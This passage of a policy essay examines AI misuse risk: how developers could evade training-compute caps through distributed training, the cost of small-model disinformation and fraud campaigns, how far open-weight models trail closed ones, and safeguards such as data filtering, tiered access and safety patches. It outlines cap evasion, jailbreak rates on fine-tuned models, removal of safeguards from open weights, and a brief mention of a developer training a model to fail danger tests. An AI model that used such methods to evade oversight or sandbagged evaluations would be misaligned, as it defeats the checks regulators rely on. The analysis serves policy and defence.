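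| Training compute reached | Cost of the hardware | Equivalent compute, well used in one place | Limit passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | MIRI's training cap |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | EU line for systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | California's line |

The cheapest way to pass the first limit overshoots it slightly, so the equivalent figure is higher than the target. At larger scales the losses grow quickly. Exchanging updates less often wastes 2–10% of the compute and compression wastes about 1%, but averaging many copies that have diverged can waste 10–85%. Small sites also have little memory, so the evader has to train a fairly small model on far more data than is efficient. To reach 10^26 FLOP on Rahman's measure, the chips would have to do about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The evader would spend $3.8 billion on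 a model no better than one that a single data centre could train with about as much compute as GPT-4 used.

These figures depend on the developer being patient and well-resourced. Rahman allows up to two years for each run, although he finds six months would still be enough to pass the limits. He also assumes the developer has as much good training data as it needs, which is doubtful at the top of the range. The formulas come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and Rahman applies them to up to 250 times as many copies.

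Slowing AI progress could help evaders by making longer training runs worthwhile. When chips and methods improve quickly, a long run is pointless, because someone who starts later with better tools will finish with a better model. Rahman calculates that no run should now last more than about four and a half months. If an agreement like MIRI's slowed progress as much as he assumes, that limit would rise to about two years. Evaders could then use fewer chips for longer, although this would also give investigators more time to find them.

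### One person and a funded group

The largest published run of this kind is much smaller than Rahman's upper scenarios. Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and roughly matched the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. That is about eight times the reference budget, half of MIRI's proposed cap and a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 line. Earlier projects, including INTELLECT-1, trained models of about 10 billion parameters across several continents, but these models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size. Large companies have also trained models, including GPT-4.5, across several data centres, but they can use much faster connections.

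These methods change little for someone acting alone, because splitting up the chips doesn't make them cheaper and usually means buying more of them. Even the cheapest of Rahman's scenarios costs 16 times the reference budget. A person who can afford only 16 chips has no need to split them up, since they all fit in one room.

Decentralised training could spare a developer the cost of chips by using those of volunteers. Kryś and colleagues estimate that start-ups working on it had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. A malicious developer would still have to persuade many volunteers to help without telling them why. A careless developer seems a more realistic worry, because a community project could train a capable model with good intentions and then publish it.

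A group with tens of millions of dollars could easily pass 10^24 FLOP and might reach 10^25. It would have little reason to hide from today's laws, which impose duties rather than bans, but a cap on compute would make secrecy worth the extra cost.

Rahman thinks that governments could detect such a group by combining several measures. He rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against anyone except a state, though most existing chips can't report their location. Rewards for whistleblowers could start immediately and would work better against larger operations, since a network of hundreds or thousands of sites needs many people to install and maintain it. He also wants MIRI to add a memory limit to its definition of a registered cluster. That would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by about half and require around five times as many sites for a model of the same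 quality.

Watching internet traffic would be much less useful, because the exchanges can use less bandwidth than an average American household has and are easy to disguise. Ansari notes that the classifiers that recognise AI training inside a data centre also lose accuracy when someone spreads the work across providers. None of these measures would do much against a person with 16 chips, who has no staff to inform on them and doesn't need to move data between sites.

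### Small models for biology

The calculations so far concern general-purpose language models, but a specialised model can be dangerous with far less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host. It also puts the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, at 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in the same year.

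At the reference budget's prices, 10^20 FLOP costs about $170, and that amount of compute is far below any workable cap. The price dates from 2020 and leaves out data, failed attempts and researchers' salaries. Biological models have since become more capable, but the cheap ones haven't become harder to train.

It is less clear whether a model this small could help someone kill many people. An attacker using AlphaFold would still need to know which protein to make and how to turn it into a weapon. The drug-design system that researchers redirected to design toxic molecules in 2022 comes closer to providing that help, because it proposed the harmful substances itself.

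In specialised fields, good data is often scarcer than chips, so restricting access to the most dangerous datasets would probably prevent more misuse there than restricting compute. General-purpose models may still be more useful than specialised ones to a person with little training, because they can explain each step and help when something goes wrong. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models.

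### Why the leaders get there first

Falling compute requirements help large companies as well as individuals. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, where a fixed capability becomes cheaper, and a performance effect, where a fixed budget buys a better model. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The same improvement let anyone still spending $1,000 get a better classifier.

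The biggest spenders should therefore reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones, followed by companies with less money and finally individuals. This delay, whose length is given by the formula earlier in the section, means that even a failing compute barrier gives defenders some warning and time to prepare. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that leading companies can adopt any distributed training method that works and apply it to far more chips.

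Pilz and colleagues list several reasons the lead could be smaller or less useful than this suggests. A company may not notice that its model has a dangerous capability until the public is using it. It may also release the model's weights, which ends the delay at once. The lead also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Accuracy at reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% in the early 2000s, and more compute stopped helping. If a moderately good model is enough to design a toxin, a company's much better model gives it no advantage at that task and may not help it find a cure.

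This last objection seems the most serious for individual misuse. A company in a commercial race cares about being ahead of its rivals, but a poisoner only needs a model that is good enough. Better models matter to the poisoner only if they help somebody stop the attack.

However, companies increasingly keep their best methods secret. Pilz and colleagues observed this in 2023, when OpenAI published almost nothing about how it had trained GPT-4. Secrecy slows the spread of new methods, so individuals may improve more slowly than the leading companies. The benchmark studies can't be used to estimate how much more slowly, because secretive companies also tend to hide how much compute they use.

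### Would a lasting cap need limits on research?

If better methods keep lowering the compute needed, a government that wants a cap to last has to keep lowering the cap or slow the research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), another MIRI researcher, argues that holding AI development back for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He thinks compute rules would probably become unworkable if that progress eventually allowed someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

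A cap on compute wouldn't slow algorithmic research much by itself. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s, half the number of chips in the reference budget's 104-day run. A government therefore couldn't stop this research just by controlling large clusters.

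"A few months" fits the faster estimates better than the slower ones. The compute needed for a capability falls tenfold in about ten months at a rate of 16× a year, and in 2.1 years at 3×. A cap might also slow the faster rates, which depend partly on followers learning from stronger models. Nobody would be allowed to train new models above the limit, though developers could still learn from existing ones. Barnett's general conclusion holds at any of these rates, but a cap without research limits might stay effective for years rather than months.

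Research limits could make the compute barrier last much longer if they worked. For his treaty scenario, Rahman assumes that they would slow software progress to 50% a year, or 1.5×. At that rate, the wait from 10^25 FLOP to the reference budget would be 12.6 years. Enforcement would be intrusive. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He thinks this may be possible because few people can advance the frontier, but it would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

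These limits might restrict safety research. Barnett would ideally restrict only work that increases general capabilities, but he leaves the exact scope open. By that standard, researchers could still test models for dangerous abilities and build tools to detect misuse, since neither reduces the compute needed for training. Post-training is harder to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety but also gets more useful work out of the same compute.

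Rahman's paper shows how hard it would be to separate safety research from research that should be restricted. He wrote it to close a gap in MIRI's proposal, and he published a simulator so that other policy researchers could test their rules. The regime that Barnett describes would restrict research that advances distributed training, and a strict regulator might decide that the simulator does. The regulator could give only vetted researchers access to such work. Safety research would then continue, but researchers could no longer share all of it freely.

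## Misuse without training a model

Caps on compute and limits on research both target people who train models. The risk from someone who downloads a finished model or pays to use one online depends much more on how capable the model is and on its developer's safeguards against misuse.

### The hardware needed to run a model

A training run has to process trillions of tokens within a few months, so developers spread the work over many chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At the speed and price assumed for the reference budget, this would take about 1,350 H100s three months and cost $7.3 million. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a few chips can then run it.

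Speed matters less for running a finished model than for training one. The main requirement is memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights at once. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing the weights less precisely, at half a byte each, sacrifices some quality but shrinks the model to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

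The strongest open-weight models are much larger. Barnett puts them at about one terabyte, which would fill 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Standard servers have eight chips, so a user would need two, and the reference budget would cover renting those 16 chips for 104 days. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 18 H100s.

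Few individuals own a server like this, but 16 H100s rent for about $40 an hour. Many companies also host open-weight models and charge by the token, so customers don't have to set anything up. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the price of a long simulated cyberattack in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). One attempt, using 100 million tokens, cost an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The reference budget would pay for more than 2,000 attempts with GLM-5.2.

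### What a small model is enough for

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), from the American policy institute RAND, examines what one person could do with models of under 30 billion parameters. Puri first downloaded the benchmark scores of more than 5,000 open models from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions, then tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. He seems to have collected the data in the first half of 2025, when the best model on the list scored 52%.

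A smaller model can cost as much to train as a larger one. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers have trained recent open models on about 20 times more data per parameter than would make the best use of their training compute. They spend more on training and get a model that costs less to run, which also benefits anyone who downloads it.

Puri then estimated how much computing four kinds of attack would need, basing the size of the attacks on past cases. The disinformation campaign, for example, resembles a network of automated accounts that posted roughly 65,000 tweets about Brexit.

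| Simulated campaign | Output | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation from automated accounts | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | 2,500–25,000 emails | 15–30 days |
| Fake nude images for blackmail | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Telephone fraud in a cloned voice | One spoken reply | 1–2 seconds |

Puri measured the computing power needed to produce text, images and speech on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. He varied the size of each campaign at random and widened the range of estimates tenfold in both directions, to allow for steps he had left out and for more efficient software. Ten V100s were enough for even the highest estimate in every campaign. He found that a buyer could get them on eBay for a few thousand dollars. A single V100, or an Apple desktop chip that the United States does not restrict for export,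 could also handle much of the range.

Assuming 2 FLOP per parameter per token leads to a similar estimate. The largest disinformation campaign consists of 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. Writing them with a 30-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which costs about a dollar at the reference budget's prices. The real cost would be higher, but still trivial, because running a model uses chips less efficiently than training does.

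A government might respond by lowering its compute thresholds. Puri compared the attacks with five ordinary uses of AI and concluded that all five need more compute, so a limit low enough to stop the attacks would restrict business and research first. His figures only partly support this. Training a system that recommends advertisements takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, more than the estimate above for the posts, and predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18. But he puts a day of call-centre transcription at no more than 10^14 and a day of screening a company's email at no more than 10^15. The email figure also seems to contain an error, because 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each would produce 10 million tokens, and he used 800,000.

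His policy conclusion survives these problems. No government could ban a dollar's worth of computing without also banning a great deal of harmless work.

The larger uncertainty is whether the attacks would succeed. Puri accepts that benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is and that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough. He cites a study in which models with 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. His evidence on fraudulent emails is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model, though some small open models have since overtaken it in a public ranking.

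The simulation also covers only producing text, images and sound. Attackers would still need accounts to post from and a way to collect the money, and the email simulation assumes they have already broken into the company's email accounts. Compute was probably never the main obstacle to these crimes. Puri concedes that limits on compute could still restrain attacks that get worse with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of drones. Biological weapons and serious cyberattacks may need much stronger models than the ones he studied, so it matters how soon such models can be downloaded.

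### How far open-weight models trail

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Estimates from the past year range from three to seven months.

| Measured by | Published | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
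| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged behind closed models by 6 to 10 months.

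A few weeks later, AISI tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these results are evidence about small, poorly protected companies. Given 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never used one to run code of its own choosing, while the best US models did so with 20 on average.

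These estimates of the lag could be too low or too high. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't tune their models to, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests often use outside hosts, whose copies of a model may perform worse than the original. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also warns against applying its results to anything other than cyberattacks, so they can't be used to estimate the lag in biology.

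The lag may also change after a sudden advance. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had measured. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six- or seven-month lag is for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index. Z.ai, which also made GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3 in August. Six or seven months before that was the start of the year, so GLM-5.3 had apparently not matched the April jump.

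A model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the best models. Software developers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. At that price, the reference budget would pay for about a hundred attacks.

Waiting for someone else to release a model is usually much quicker than waiting for training to become cheap. Even at the fastest rate of algorithmic progress considered earlier, an individual would wait more than a year before the reference budget could pay for a run that takes 10^25 FLOP today. An open-weight model with similar abilities may appear in four to seven months. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched frontier performance within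 a year.

### What developers can do before release

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. Any safety measure therefore has to be in place before release and survive tampering.

One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times better than earlier protections added after training.

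That protection depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find the right text, not on compute. By the training formula, a 300-million-token run on a model this size costs about $20. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering should therefore hinder novices more than experts, and novices are the people AI would help most.

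Filtering is less suited to preventing cyberattacks, since good programmers also need the knowledge used to find flaws in software. For example, Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that it built the model of that name from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made every improvement in post-training. The model's cyber capability grew faster than the company expected, and it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting flaws.

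Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to estimate how dangerous the models could become if misused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

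Worst-case testing is more informative than testing a model with its safeguards in place, but comparison with existing open models is a weak standard. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases can add up to a large one. The test results also depend on the methods available at the time. Z.ai's experience suggests that better post-training can make an existing model much more dangerous within months of its release.

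A developer can also delay or cancel a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. Z.ai then released it under a licence that allows almost any use. Two weeks may be enough to repair some important programs, but it is short compared with a lag of several months, and most organisations would struggle to update all their systems that quickly.

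UK AISI and CAISI published findings from their outside testing of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before the planned release of the weights, and the testing did not delay the release. Meta has gone further than delaying a release. It allowed anyone to download its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company's own service. A company may have commercial reasons for keeping a model closed, and it can reverse that decision.

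Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that restricting open weights may move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, so people in many other countries rely on models they can download and adapt. He expects that if those models disappeared, users would turn to unofficial channels and foreign providers with less oversight. His evidence includes smuggled chips and employees who use chatbots their employers have banned.

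Neither example involves someone seeking a dangerous model that its developer has withheld. People can switch to another open model only if an equally capable one exists. Gomes's objection is therefore strong against one country or company acting alone, but weaker against withholding the few models that are clearly more capable than any other open model. Withholding only those would also preserve most of the benefits of open models, including their value to safety researchers.

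### Controls on hosted models

A company that hosts its model can continue to guard against misuse after release. It can screen requests and answers with classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise dangerous material. It can look for suspicious patterns in an account's activity over weeks and close the account. If somebody finds a way around a safeguard, the company can fix the safeguard for every user at once or withdraw the model.

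Hosting a model makes these controls possible but doesn't guarantee that they work. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The agencies tested versions of the US models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so the results don't show how well those safeguards would work against an attacker.

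Screening is hardest when harmful and harmless requests look alike. Puri's example is a script for telephone fraud, which can read much like one for ordinary telemarketing. Security work has the same problem, since a company testing its own network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. In such cases, knowing who the user is helps more than making the filter stricter.

Under tiered access, a company offers the public a restricted service and gives fuller capabilities to customers it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A lone attacker would have to impersonate an organisation, steal a customer's login or already work for one. Any of these is harder than opening an ordinary account, and misuse would leave a trail for investigators.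 But independent researchers and small firms may find it hard to qualify.

Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts so that none looks suspicious, or move to open-weight models. Puri expects account closures to make offline models more attractive. Closing accounts would still partly succeed, because the attacker would have to use a model several months behind the best hosted ones. This benefit shrinks as open models catch up, and disappears for any task that an open model already does well enough.

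### Proposals to govern inference

Some researchers want governments to regulate the running of models as well as their training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that rules about training compute miss more as developers get better results by letting models reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari suggests that a model that uses much more compute to answer might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that would otherwise take 10^26.

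He reviews 20 ways to monitor inference, verify what a provider is running or enforce limits. Fifteen already exist in some commercial form, though not always one that a regulator could rely on. He rated the methods himself, and a second person who checked seven of the ratings agreed with five. The methods work only if the provider cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. Many individuals who might misuse a hosted model have that level of skill, so the finding is fairly encouraging for companies that want to stop them. The ratings do not apply to models that people run on their own machines.

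Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training. Training a large model is a long job that a cloud provider can ask the customer about, whereas inference arrives as a stream of small requests, often sent by other programs. Monitoring each request also intrudes more on privacy than recording how many chips a customer rents, because it reveals what people are asking.

Barnett writes that if somebody created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would need to monitor even small groups of chips, either to detect forbidden work or to make sure the chips ran only approved models. Deleting the model would not be enough, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. He thinks containing such a model might be prohibitively difficult and that governments should prevent its training instead.

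Gomes is more hopeful about controls built into hardware. He proposes chips that can prove what they are running, and limits on how much computing anyone can do without that proof. He acknowledges that older chips would stay in use for years. A more basic problem is that Puri's campaigns would run on an Apple desktop computer, so the controls would have to cover ordinary personal computers. Few democracies would accept that, and it would be a very costly way to stop fraud that takes a dollar of computing.

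Regulating the companies that host open-weight models seems more practical. The strongest open models need servers that few individuals own, so many people will use them through a host. Hosts could screen requests and close accounts, much as developers of closed models do. A determined attacker could rent chips and run the model privately, but that takes more skill and money. The protection would last until an equally capable model could run on a home computer. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, that could be only a few months after the open-weight release.

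### What compute rules can still reach

If someone downloads a model or pays to use one, a rule about training compute can affect them only through the company that trained or released it. The current thresholds miss many of these companies. Epoch AI estimates that eight prominent open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and roughly a twentieth of California's. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would have banned all eight.

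In the EU, these developers would have only the lighter duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission put a model in the stricter class because of its capabilities. Gomes notes a similar gap for people who alter a model. EU guidelines make them responsible as providers only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little compute to count. In the United States, the White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. The scheme does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

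Governments could instead require developers to test any model above a certain level of capability before releasing its weights. Puri favours rules based on capability, but warns that tests quickly go out of date and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. Seven of the eight models in Epoch AI's estimates came from Chinese companies, so a testing requirement would also need China's cooperation or have to apply to the websites where people download the weights.

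## What published safety research does for careless developers

A duty to test models before release would fall mainly on companies. Someone working alone, who downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result, will probably never hear from a regulator. But a careless developer means no harm, and might use a safety method that was easy to find and apply. In Bengio's formula, this would lower C, the chance that someone builds a dangerous system by mistake.

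### What there is to share

Safety research gives other developers methods, tools and information they can use. Training methods change what a model learns. For example, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. Danger tests measure how far a model will help with harmful requests. Filters and monitoring tools check what goes into a model and what comes out. Interpretability tools help researchers study what happens inside a model. Gemma Scope, for example, breaks the internal activity of Google's open Gemma models into features that researchers can try to understand. Incident reports describe what went wrong elsewhere.

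A developer who fine-tunes another company's model can't change its original training data, but can run a test or install a filter. The filter helps only while the developer hosts the model, because anyone running an open-weight model can easily disable the filters supplied with it (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Researchers can publish their work, share it with selected bodies or keep it secret. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) suggests how AISI and CAISI, then both called AI safety institutes, could decide what to share with their counterparts abroad. She asks whether the information might belong to a company, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. Evaluation standards and the software for running tests raise neither problem, so she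 recommends sharing them by default. She recommends deciding case by case whether to share detailed test methods, because the techniques that bring out a model's dangerous abilities could also help someone misuse it. She advises the institutes to normally withhold model weights and the results of tests on unreleased models.

Selective sharing works for governments and large laboratories because they know one another. Unaffiliated developers do not receive what is shared this way, and benefit only from safety research that is public or already built into the model. This is a problem for Thurnherr's middle category, research that is shared selectively, because it includes the detailed tests these developers would need to find out whether a model is dangerous.

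### Bostrom's argument for openness about safety

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) distinguished openness about safety from openness about everything else. He considered companies racing to build superintelligence. If they all have the same algorithms and source code, the race is closer, and the leader can't pause without risking its lead. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A company with a year's lead could take those six months, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would lose its lead to a less careful company. A close race would also rule out a safety measure that made the system run a hundred times slower.

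Sharing a control method seems much less likely to tighten the race, because learning it doesn't bring a rival much closer to building the system. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. In his abstract, he more cautiously calls it "plausibly positive".

Bostrom also tentatively gives two reasons why letting outsiders take part might improve safety more than performance. First, developers get frequent feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and an outsider may correct them. Second, safety is a public good, so it benefits people who did not contribute to it. Outsiders have less to gain from the system's performance than the company does, so they may put a larger share of their effort into safety.

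Careless individuals, too, get less feedback about safety than about capability. A programmer sees at once whether fine-tuning has made a model better at writing code, but ordinary use may never show that the model has also become more willing to help with a cyberattack. The argument about racing matters less here, since a hobbyist usually has no lead to protect. Bostrom's proviso about spillover is harder to meet than it sounds, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable and therefore more useful, as Thurnherr notes.

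### When a developer adopts a safety method

Publishing a method only helps if somebody then uses it. A developer who thinks about money will adopt a safety method if

fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm × share the developer bears > cost of adoption.

Suppose a safety method cuts the chance of a $2 million loss by one percentage point, which reduces the developer's expected loss by $20,000. Inventing the method in-house would cost $200,000, but installing it would cost only $5,000 once someone has published it with working code.

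| Developer | Expected loss avoided | Adopts at $200,000? | Adopts at $5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, bears all of the harm | $20,000 | No | Yes |
| Careless, bears 5% of the harm | $1,000 | No | No |
| Malicious | Nothing | No | No |

These figures are invented, but they show how publication can change the decision of a developer like the first, who would have to pay for the damage. The second developer still doesn't install the method, although spending $5,000 on it would prevent $20,000 of expected harm. That decision could change if the developer had to bear more than a quarter of the harm, perhaps under a liability law, or if the method cost less than $1,000 to install. A safeguard turned on by default in popular fine-tuning software might cost almost nothing. Lowering the cost wouldn't persuade the malicious developer, who intends the harm.

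Many careless developers probably resemble the second one. If a stranger uses a model in an attack, most of the damage falls on the victims. François, Péran and colleagues write in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) that where regulation is unsettled, reputational risk often remains a key motive for developers to adopt safety measures. An anonymous account that uploads models has much less reputation to protect than a company with a brand.

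The formula also depends on what the developer believes. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can remove its safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) think that most well-intentioned developers are "likely unaware" of this, though they base this on judgement and not a survey. If they are right, many developers would ignore even a free safeguard because they see no danger. Danger tests and incident reports could then matter more than cheaper methods, since developers can learn from them that the problem exists.

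### How much safety careless fine-tuning costs

Public fine-tunes give some idea of how much fine-tuning can damage a model's safety. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested fine-tunes of small Llama and Qwen models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They scored each model on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests and general knowledge. The Llama fine-tunes averaged 4.9 points lower on general safety than the official instruction-tuned model. The Qwen fine-tunes showed no average fall in safety, but they refused more harmless requests.

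The Llama result exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning. One of the eight models Han and Takahashi counted is Meta's original model, before it was trained to follow instructions, and it scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the average fall is 3.1 points. A single fine-tune accounts for most of that, and another became six points safer. Han and Takahashi also chose models with good documentation and deliberately included some that people had made unsafe, so the average doesn't represent what careless developers usually do.

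A second set of tests suggests a larger effect. *NeST* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded 44.5% of the time against the original models and 53.8% of the time against ten fine-tuned versions. For a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini adapted to reasoning in Chinese, the rate rose from 25.7% to 58.0%. Measurements like these are noisy. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety scores, so a developer who gets a good result from a single test may just have been lucky.

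Both papers also offer a repair. Han and Takahashi compare a safe model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a "direction" associated with safe behaviour. They turn it into a small change to the weights that a developer can apply to any fine-tune of the same original model without further training. On the Llama models, the patch raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered them, with little effect on general ability or on responses to harmless requests. The side effects were worse on the Qwen models. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch would resist an attacker who tried to defeat it, but it doesn't need to in order to help a careless developer.

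The case for publication is very strong here, because somebody does the difficult work once for each family of models and thousands of developers could then use the result. The remaining obstacle is that developers have to hear about it and think it worth the effort.

### The cost of using what is already public

Published methods can still take a lot of work to use. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code for 31 safety benchmarks published between late 2022 and late 2024. Two doctoral researchers worked separately on each repository, using a server with four data-centre chips, and gave up if the code didn't run within four hours. Even counting the better of the two attempts, only 39% of the repositories ran without changes, and only 16% had flawless installation guides. These problems did not become significantly less common over the period.

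Chu and colleagues also found that papers with ready-to-run code attracted more citations, while papers whose code needed repairs did not. This fits the adoption formula, since people seem to use a test more when it takes less effort. But citations come from other researchers, who need tests for their own papers. A developer with a weekend project doesn't have that need and has less patience.

The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024, aimed in part to reduce this cost. More than 45 researchers and practitioners took part. François and colleagues, who wrote up the results, explain that a developer who rents a closed model usually gets some safety measures with it, such as a filter on requests and answers, while one who builds on an open model has to assemble them. The available tools often duplicate one another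 or don't work together, which adds time and expense. Participants wanted open tools that fit together, work in more languages and let outsiders inspect how they make decisions.

They also argued that debates about openness focus on people who intend harm and overlook well-intentioned developers, who contribute to many of today's most pressing risks. Their examples include medical transcription software that invented treatments. Such errors are serious, but far less so than a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, and a filter that catches them may do nothing to prevent either. Several participants worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta and Mistral, so it isn't surprising that they preferred better tools to tighter restrictions, but that doesn't invalidate their point about the cost of adoption.

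Some methods are already cheap for someone who trains a model from scratch. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues took less than 1% of the compute later used to train the model, which would be less than $1,000 on the reference budget of $100,000. The filter also removed many harmless documents, and a developer worried about losing useful knowledge might mind that more than the expense.

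### Do developers use published methods?

Model documentation offers some evidence, mostly about large companies. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and looked for safeguards suited to models that anyone can alter.

| Safeguard | Families that reported it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
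| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and altered versions | 0 |

Some of the six gave the subject only one to three sentences. Only OpenAI, whose worst-case study of gpt-oss was described earlier, reported tampering tests. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may use a method without mentioning it. They also left out ordinary refusal training and content filters, which are probably the published methods developers use most. The numbers may be low partly because some techniques, such as tamper-resistant training, don't yet work well enough for developers to adopt.

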